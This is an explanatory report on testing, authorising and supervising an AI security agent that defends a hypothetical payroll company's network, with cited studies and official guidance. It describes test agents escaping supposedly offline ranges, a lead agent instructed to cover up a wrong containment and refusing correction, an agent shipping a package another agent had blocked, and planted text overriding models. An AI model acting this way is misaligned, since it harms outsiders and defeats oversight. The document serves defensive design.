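The payroll company could build a test that accounts for the people its agent might hurt. The test would need a copy of the company's network on a cyber range, with four additions.

The first is simulated customers. The 200 client firms submit their payrolls and check the portal, and software records when each of the 10,000 employees would be paid. Each employee needs only a record of what a late payment would cost them, not a simulated computer. The test can then report the losses of the 50 most vulnerable employees separately.

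In the second case, the attacker connects through a mobile network's address that staff at 30 of the client firms also use. Under Cai and colleagues' rules, the agent gets only the clues that a real responder would have, so nobody tells it that the address is shared.

The third involves a bystander's machine. The attacker routes some traffic through a hijacked home router, and the agent has software that could disable it. The rule about scoring only results needs an exception here, because an agent that broke into the router and happened to damage nothing would get a perfect score for outside harm. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that success at a task doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its permitted scope. Any attempt to alter the router should count as a failure, whatever the result.

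The last addition is a separate score for harm to third parties. The testers can restore the network to the same starting point and run it three times. The first run has an attack and no response, and shows what the intruder would do to third parties. The second adds the agent, and shows what happens to them when it responds. The third has no attack but repeats the same defensive actions at the same times, and shows what the response does to them by itself.

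If the company's invented estimates are right, the average losses over many runs would be:

| Run | Company | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| Attack, no response | $500,000 | $100,000 |
| Attack, agent isolates the server | $85,000 | $105,000 |
| Attack, agent blocks unfamiliar addresses | $170,000 | $40,000 |
| No attack, agent isolates the server | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| No attack, agent blocks unfamiliar addresses | $20,000 | $10,000 |

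A test that reported only the company's losses during attacks would rank isolation well ahead of blocking. Isolation would still rank first if the test added the employees' losses, because it would cost $190,000 in total, against $210,000 for blocking. Blocking ranks first when the test includes false alarms. If 40% of the runs contain no attack, as the agent's 60% estimate implies, isolation costs an average of $178,000 and blocking $138,000. A test made up entirely of attacks would therefore rank the wrong action first for this company, even if it counted everyone's losses.

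Detecting rare harms takes many runs. Blocking has a 5% chance of delaying the wages, so there is a 21% chance of seeing no delay in 30 runs, about as many as each automated defender had in Sweden. Each Swedish session took two and a half hours, including the time for the network to settle. At that pace, 300 runs would take a month on one copy of the network running continuously. Testers can save time by running the most likely cases on the range and forcing the rare ones, for example by changing the bank's address on purpose, then weighting the results by how often those cases are expected to occur.

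The payroll company's testers also have to seal the range off from the internet, or the test could harm third parties. The agent that broke into Hugging Face came from a test of hacking ability at OpenAI. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) also describes three incidents, reported by Anthropic, in which models reached real organisations' systems from an exercise that their instructions described as offline. Before the first run, the testers should try to reach the internet from every machine on the range, including the fake router.

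## Setting the agent's authority and supervising it

A test can show which action tends to work best, but not who may order it. The payroll company can't settle that during an overnight intrusion, so it needs a written list, agreed in advance, of what the agent may do alone and whom it must ask about everything else.

### Three levels of authority

The FBI's guide recommends such a list. The guide is part of Countershift, a campaign that involves all 55 of the bureau's field offices and runs from 30 November 2026 to 1 March 2027, according to *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026).

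The guide divides decisions among three levels. Some protections act automatically. The on-call responder has standing authority, meaning advance permission to take specified actions under specified conditions. The FBI's examples are disabling an account and restricting a remote connection. The owner of an essential service, meaning the person with authority over it, decides on any action that could interrupt it.

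To decide who should authorize an action, a company can consider the worst harm it could do to outside parties, how quickly and completely someone can undo it, and how much damage an intruder could do while a person decides. An agent should act alone when a mistake would do little harm and be easy to undo, and waiting is dangerous. A responder should decide when a mistake could hurt outsiders but someone on call can judge the case within minutes. The owner should decide when the harm could be large or permanent.

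These criteria conflict when an attack is fast and the response could do lasting damage. Speed alone is a poor reason to let the agent decide in such cases, because a mistaken isolation does as much harm in a fast attack as in a slow one. The company can instead let the agent take a milder action while the owner decides, or make the drastic action easier to undo, for example by preparing a standby server.

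The payroll company might divide its four options like this on payday. (The limits are invented, like the rest of the example.)

| Action | Worst effect on employees | How it ends | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | None from the action itself | Staff turn off the extra recording | The agent, after any alert |
| Revoke the account's sessions | Late wages, if the payment software uses the account | The user signs in again | The agent, after one alert, unless the payment software uses the account |
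| Block unfamiliar addresses for 30 minutes | Payments fail and staff have to resend them | The block lapses | The agent, after two independent signs, if the block will lapse at least an hour before the bank's deadline |
| Block them for longer, or closer to the deadline | Late wages | Staff lift the block | The on-call responder |
| Isolate the server | Late wages | Staff reconnect it | The head of payroll |

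Blocking appears twice because its duration changes the possible harm. The earlier estimate was a 5% chance that blocking would delay the wages, mostly because staff might forget to lift the block. A block that expires well before the deadline removes most of that risk. The company can also look up beforehand which account the payment software uses, so the agent doesn't have to guess.

On a day when no wages are due, isolating the server for a few hours would delay nobody's pay, so the on-call responder could order it. The list therefore depends on a payroll calendar, which the company must keep where an intruder on the server can't edit it.

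### Written conditions and a substitute

The FBI asks a service's owner to write down in advance when they would take it offline. Its examples are confirmed attacker control of the systems that run the service, data theft in progress and a risk to safety. The head of payroll might write "isolate if a second system confirms that bank details are leaving the server". That condition is specific enough for someone else to apply under pressure, unlike "isolate if the threat is serious".

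The owner can use the dependency map to see what the decision would interrupt. The payroll company's map should list the bank's deadline and the phone number of someone at the bank who might extend it, since a one-hour extension could prevent most of the harm from isolation.

The FBI also wants a named substitute for when the usual decision-maker can't be reached. Suppose the head of payroll answers the phone within ten minutes 70% of the time, and so does the substitute. If their absences are unrelated, at least one of them answers in that time 91% of the time. The figure will be lower if they attend the same weekly meeting, because both will be unavailable at once. The list also has to cover the cases where neither answers, perhaps by letting the responder isolate the server if the owner's written conditions are met.

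Automatic protections can interrupt legitimate work, so the FBI advises starting with narrow, reversible ones on systems the organisation has already tested. The organisation sets a time to review each protection and decides which can lapse automatically and which stay until someone confirms that the risk has passed. The payroll company's short block can lapse, but isolation should last until a person has checked the server. The FBI adds that a temporary protection can hide the need for a permanent repair, so somebody should record when that repair is due.

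### Triggering an action and undoing it

The FBI recommends testing the list as well as writing it. In an approved test, an automatic protection takes effect and notifies someone, and the person named to reverse it then does so. In a separate exercise, the substitute decides without reaching the usual approver. In its alert of 30 November 2026, CISA similarly advises organisations to designate authorised users for "preapproved and tested containment actions".

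The payroll company could start by testing the agent on a practice account. Someone signs in, the agent revokes the account's sessions, and a tester confirms that the session has ended while other users can still work. Next, the testers simulate the two signs of an intrusion that permit a block. They check that a payment file still reaches the bank's usual address, then have the responder lift the block without help from the person who installed it. This last step can reveal that the responder lacks the right password before a real incident occurs.

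Testing can also uncover automatic actions that nobody put on the list. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can act without approval even on machines that an administrator has set to require approval for repairs. The FBI suggests asking a security provider what its service blocks by itself, what it only reports and what it will never do without approval.

### Why official advice is cautious about agents

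The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is stricter than the FBI's guide. The directorate wrote it with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The six agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to require a person's approval for high-impact actions. Read strictly, this advice would stop the agent from blocking any of the payroll server's traffic on payday.

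The FBI, by contrast, suggests that organisations identify containment actions, including isolating affected systems, that can run automatically under predefined conditions. This advice is easiest to reconcile with that of the six agencies if fixed rules trigger the actions, since the agencies are mainly concerned with language models. A company could let a language model investigate and use a rule that people have tested to decide whether to act.

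The agencies want system designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide when an action needs approval. They recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and checking the agent's permissions each time it acts. An agent that checks them only at start-up may rely on permission that someone has since withdrawn.

They also recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the problem to a person. That works for an agent that approves invoices, but a defensive agent that stops may leave an intruder free to continue. For the payroll company, a short block and a phone call would be a safer default than doing nothing.

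The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues in a September 2026 post that defenders can't use AI as attackers do. Martin (2026) summarises the argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's software gets a clear signal of success, such as malware making contact with its operator. Defence often has no such signal, and its mistakes happen on the live systems it is supposed to protect. Chismon therefore wants a person to weigh each action and answer for it, and says that making autonomous defence safe enough to deploy is an unsolved problem.

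This argument is strong against letting an agent isolate a payroll server but weaker against letting it revoke a session, because software can check whether the session has ended, though not whether the intruder has gone. The NCSC's framework allows for that distinction because it judges automation on its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Predictability is a useful addition to the payroll company's criteria, since an agent can have more freedom on a server whose dependents the company knows well than on one whose dependents nobody has mapped.

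The EU AI Act may leave many of these decisions to the company. Its strictest duties, including human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, such as AI used as a safety component in running critical infrastructure. A recital excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity from that category. Recitals guide interpretation but aren't binding, and an agent that also controls pumps or railway signals might not qualify for the exclusion. An exempt agent could still harm people by cutting them off. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying those for critical infrastructure to December 2027 at the latest.

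### Enforcing the limits outside the model

Planted text can override a language model's written instructions, so other software has to enforce the list. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) describes a system in which agents propose actions and fixed code decides whether to run them.

Each agent comes as three files. A prompt tells the model how to investigate. A context file contains facts about the network, such as which services are normal there. The third file, called a manifest, lists the actions the agent may request and the details it must supply. The model can search a limited set of network records but can't change anything. It has to finish with a report in a fixed format, which the code then checks:

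1. The report contains every required field, in the right form.
2. The manifest permits the requested action.
3. The target appears in the records the agent saw during its investigation.

The code ran the first two checks live. The researchers applied the third only afterwards, so in these experiments it couldn't have stopped a block on the wrong target.

Researchers tested two agents in 18 runs of a simulated attack based on DarkSide, the ransomware used against Colonial Pipeline. One agent looked for machines receiving commands from an attacker, and the other looked for data theft. Both agents could act only by imposing a network block.

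| Model | Runs that contained the attack | Reports rejected as malformed | Valid reports that requested no action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 5 of 6 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 6 | 3 | 1 |

In the 13 successful runs, the attacker got no further than the first machine and stole no files. The block came 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt, not counting the time needed to raise the alert. In the other five runs, the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

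Strict checking can cause a system to reject reports and leave an attack unstopped. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer, so the code did nothing and the attack succeeded. Barbieri and colleagues defend accepting only a report in the final answer because an agent may have abandoned an earlier conclusion by the time it finishes. That is reasonable, but a company also needs a fallback for rejected reports, such as a call to the responder or a short block imposed by a fixed rule.

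The researchers had planned another 18 runs, but the model providers rejected the requests, in some cases because a model's name no longer worked. An agent can therefore stop working without being attacked, so the company also needs an alarm for this kind of failure.

In one successful run, a single outside address carried both the attacker's traffic and the network's own monitoring data, on different ports. The agent identified the attacker's port, and the system blocked only that port. Blocking the whole address would have cut off the monitoring. Narrow blocks also protect innocent outside users who share an address with an attacker.

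Every run included some harmful activity, so the study can't show how often the agents would block something by mistake. The system also lacks time-limited blocks and doesn't require several people to approve actions on shared infrastructure. Both measures would help protect outsiders. The three checks don't assess whether a permitted action is wise. For example, if the payroll company's bank had changed its address that morning, a block on the new address could pass all three.

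The payroll company can add checks that use its own trusted records. Its code could refuse a block that would run too close to the bank's deadline, or one on an address a hospital relies on. It could also limit how many blocks the agent makes in a day, so that an attacker can't stop wages from being paid by triggering one short block after another. If the manifest leaves out isolation, the code will reject any request from the model to isolate the server, even if planted text led the model to make it.

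### The wrong gateway

Designers sometimes add a second agent to check the first agent's work, but this check may have no effect. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) found this in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, a study of more than 2,500 runs in which AI agents with separate information and instructions had to work together.

In one simulated intrusion, the lead agent had contained a gateway called vpn-gw-1, but an analyst agent had records that traced the attack to vpn-gw-2. The analyst pointed out the conflict and asked the lead to contain vpn-gw-2. The lead refused and left vpn-gw-1 contained. The analyst's final report named the right gateway in its text but the wrong one in the field for the contained machine. The run still scored 0.71 out of 1.

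The researchers had privately instructed the lead agent to cover up what had happened. The case therefore shows what a misdirected lead agent can do when nobody else can overrule it, but not how often agents choose the wrong machine. If the gateways had been real, people who connected through vpn-gw-1 would have lost access while the intruder kept a way in.

The wider results suggest that the weakness extends beyond this case. Shekkizhar and colleagues found no run in which an agent went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. In a software-release task, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but this message could not stop the release, and the agent in charge shipped the package anyway.

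The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. This protects outsiders only if software enforces the decisions. If agents disagree about the target before a containment action, the software should hold the action and call a responder. If an agent objects afterwards, the software should alert the responder but not release the machine automatically. Otherwise, an intruder who controlled one agent could use it to undo the defence.

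Shekkizhar and colleagues also describe agents that acted on expired approvals or loosened a restriction when they passed a task on. The code should therefore record the machine, the permitted action and an expiry time with each approval, and check all three just before the action runs.

### How much a human approver helps

People can improve the agent's results, as they did in the Swedish cyber-range test and the simulation of confidence cut-offs. But each person in the Swedish test watched only one network, and human review in the simulation took almost as long as the average intruder takes to spread.

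A person also has less time for each decision when alerts arrive together. In the payroll example, the detector flagged 68 servers, 19 of which were compromised. If one person spent ten minutes on each server, they would finish only two in the 29 minutes an average intruder needs, and the last would wait more than 11 hours. Requiring approval for everything would therefore leave most of the compromised servers undefended for hours.

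People can also start approving an agent's actions out of habit. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, warns that automation bias (trusting a machine's suggestions too readily) is a bigger concern with more capable agents. It wants organisations to require approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether human oversight still works.

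The payroll figures show how much an inattentive approver matters. If the agent asks to isolate the server when the chance of an intrusion is 60%, the server is clean in the other 40% of cases. Refusing in those cases saves the company $60,000 each time, which averages $24,000 across all such requests. A ten-minute wait costs an expected $24,000, so even an approver who caught every wrong request would only break even. If the agent first blocks unfamiliar addresses, the wait costs $7,200, and the approver is worth having if they catch more than 30% of the wrong requests.

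Counting the employees' losses lowers that threshold to about 14%, because a wrong isolation also costs them an expected $100,000. This assumes the wait costs them a fifth as much as it costs the company. An approver who always says yes is still worse than none, since the company pays for the delay and gets no protection.

The company can measure how often approvers accept wrong requests by including some in its exercises. If an approver accepts 19 of 20, the company should change the process instead of relying on the approver's signature. Sending fewer requests would probably help, and so would requiring the approver to name the evidence for the target before the approval button works.

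Pandey and Bhujang found that planted text can corrupt a model's log summaries, so even an attentive approver could authorise the wrong action after reading one. Fixed code should show the approver the original log entries, the outside parties likely to be harmed and the alternatives next to the agent's request.

An approver gives people someone to hold responsible, as Chismon wants. But a responder who has 30 seconds and a misleading summary can't fairly be blamed for the result. Responsibility should also fall on whoever set the limits, chose the evidence on the screen and decided how many requests one person would handle.

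### Records, notice and complaints

After each action, the company needs a record of the evidence the agent had, the alternatives it considered, the harm it predicted, the permission it used and the time someone undid the action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying agents write access to their logs and requiring a person to approve any deletion of audit records. CISA recommends a separate, protected platform for security logs.

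The FBI suggests keeping login and administrative logs for at least 90 days. Records of actions that affect outsiders may need to be kept longer, because those affected can take months to notice a block, as the Portuguese hosting company in the Piracy Shield study did.

Outside parties also need to know what happened while they can still respond. If the payroll company isolates its server, it should tell the 200 client firms at once that wages may be late, when it expects to pay the wages and whom to call. The firms can then warn their employees, some of whom may be able to arrange a later rent payment. The company can disclose the delay even if it has to leave out details that would help the intruder.

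Some of the people affected won't be on any customer list, so the notice that blocked visitors see should give a reference number and a contact they can reach from another connection. The DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, warns in *The Future of Agentic AI* that people may find it difficult to contest an agent's decision, such as a refused refund. Contesting a block is even harder for someone who doesn't know that an agent imposed it.

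Complaints about a block should go to a person who can lift it, not back to the agent. That person should check each complaint against a trusted record, because an attacker could complain to regain access. If the case is unclear, they may be able to restore one service, such as email, and keep the rest blocked. Anyone wrongly blocked should get an explanation and, if they lost money, a way to claim it back.

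The company should then compare the predicted harm with what happened. It can learn little from one incident, because a block with a 5% chance of delaying wages will usually cause no delay, and when it does cause one, the harm will be 20 times the predicted average. A vendor can learn more by combining results from similar customers. If its agent makes 40 such blocks, it should expect about two delays. If the 5% estimate were right, six or more delays would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so a vendor that sees that many should lower the agent's authority and look for the error.

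That comparison needs information from outside the company's network. A server log can show when the payments went out, but only employees know whether they paid late fees. The payroll company could survey a sample of them after a payment delay, including some who didn't complain.

### Taking authority away

The company should also write down what would cost the agent its authority. For example, the agent could lose the power to block addresses if:

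- it tries to act outside its permitted list;
- a block harms an outside party that the dependency map had missed;
- staff can't undo one of its actions within the promised time;
- part of its log is missing;
- its vendor changes the underlying model.

If the agent's model is replaced, its permission should lapse until it passes the tests again, even if it has done nothing wrong. The new model may behave differently from the one the company tested.

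The six agencies recommend reducing an agent's autonomy after failures and automatically restricting its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Automatic restriction is sensible because a faulty agent can act again before anyone reads the first report. But an attacker could provoke a failure to switch off the defence. The payroll company's fixed rules should therefore keep working when the agent loses its authority, and the on-call responder should take over the decisions the agent used to make.

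According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. The person who can stop it also needs a list of every action still in force. Switching off the payroll agent won't reconnect the server or lift a block. If the agent was also supposed to end the block on time, the block may last until someone notices.
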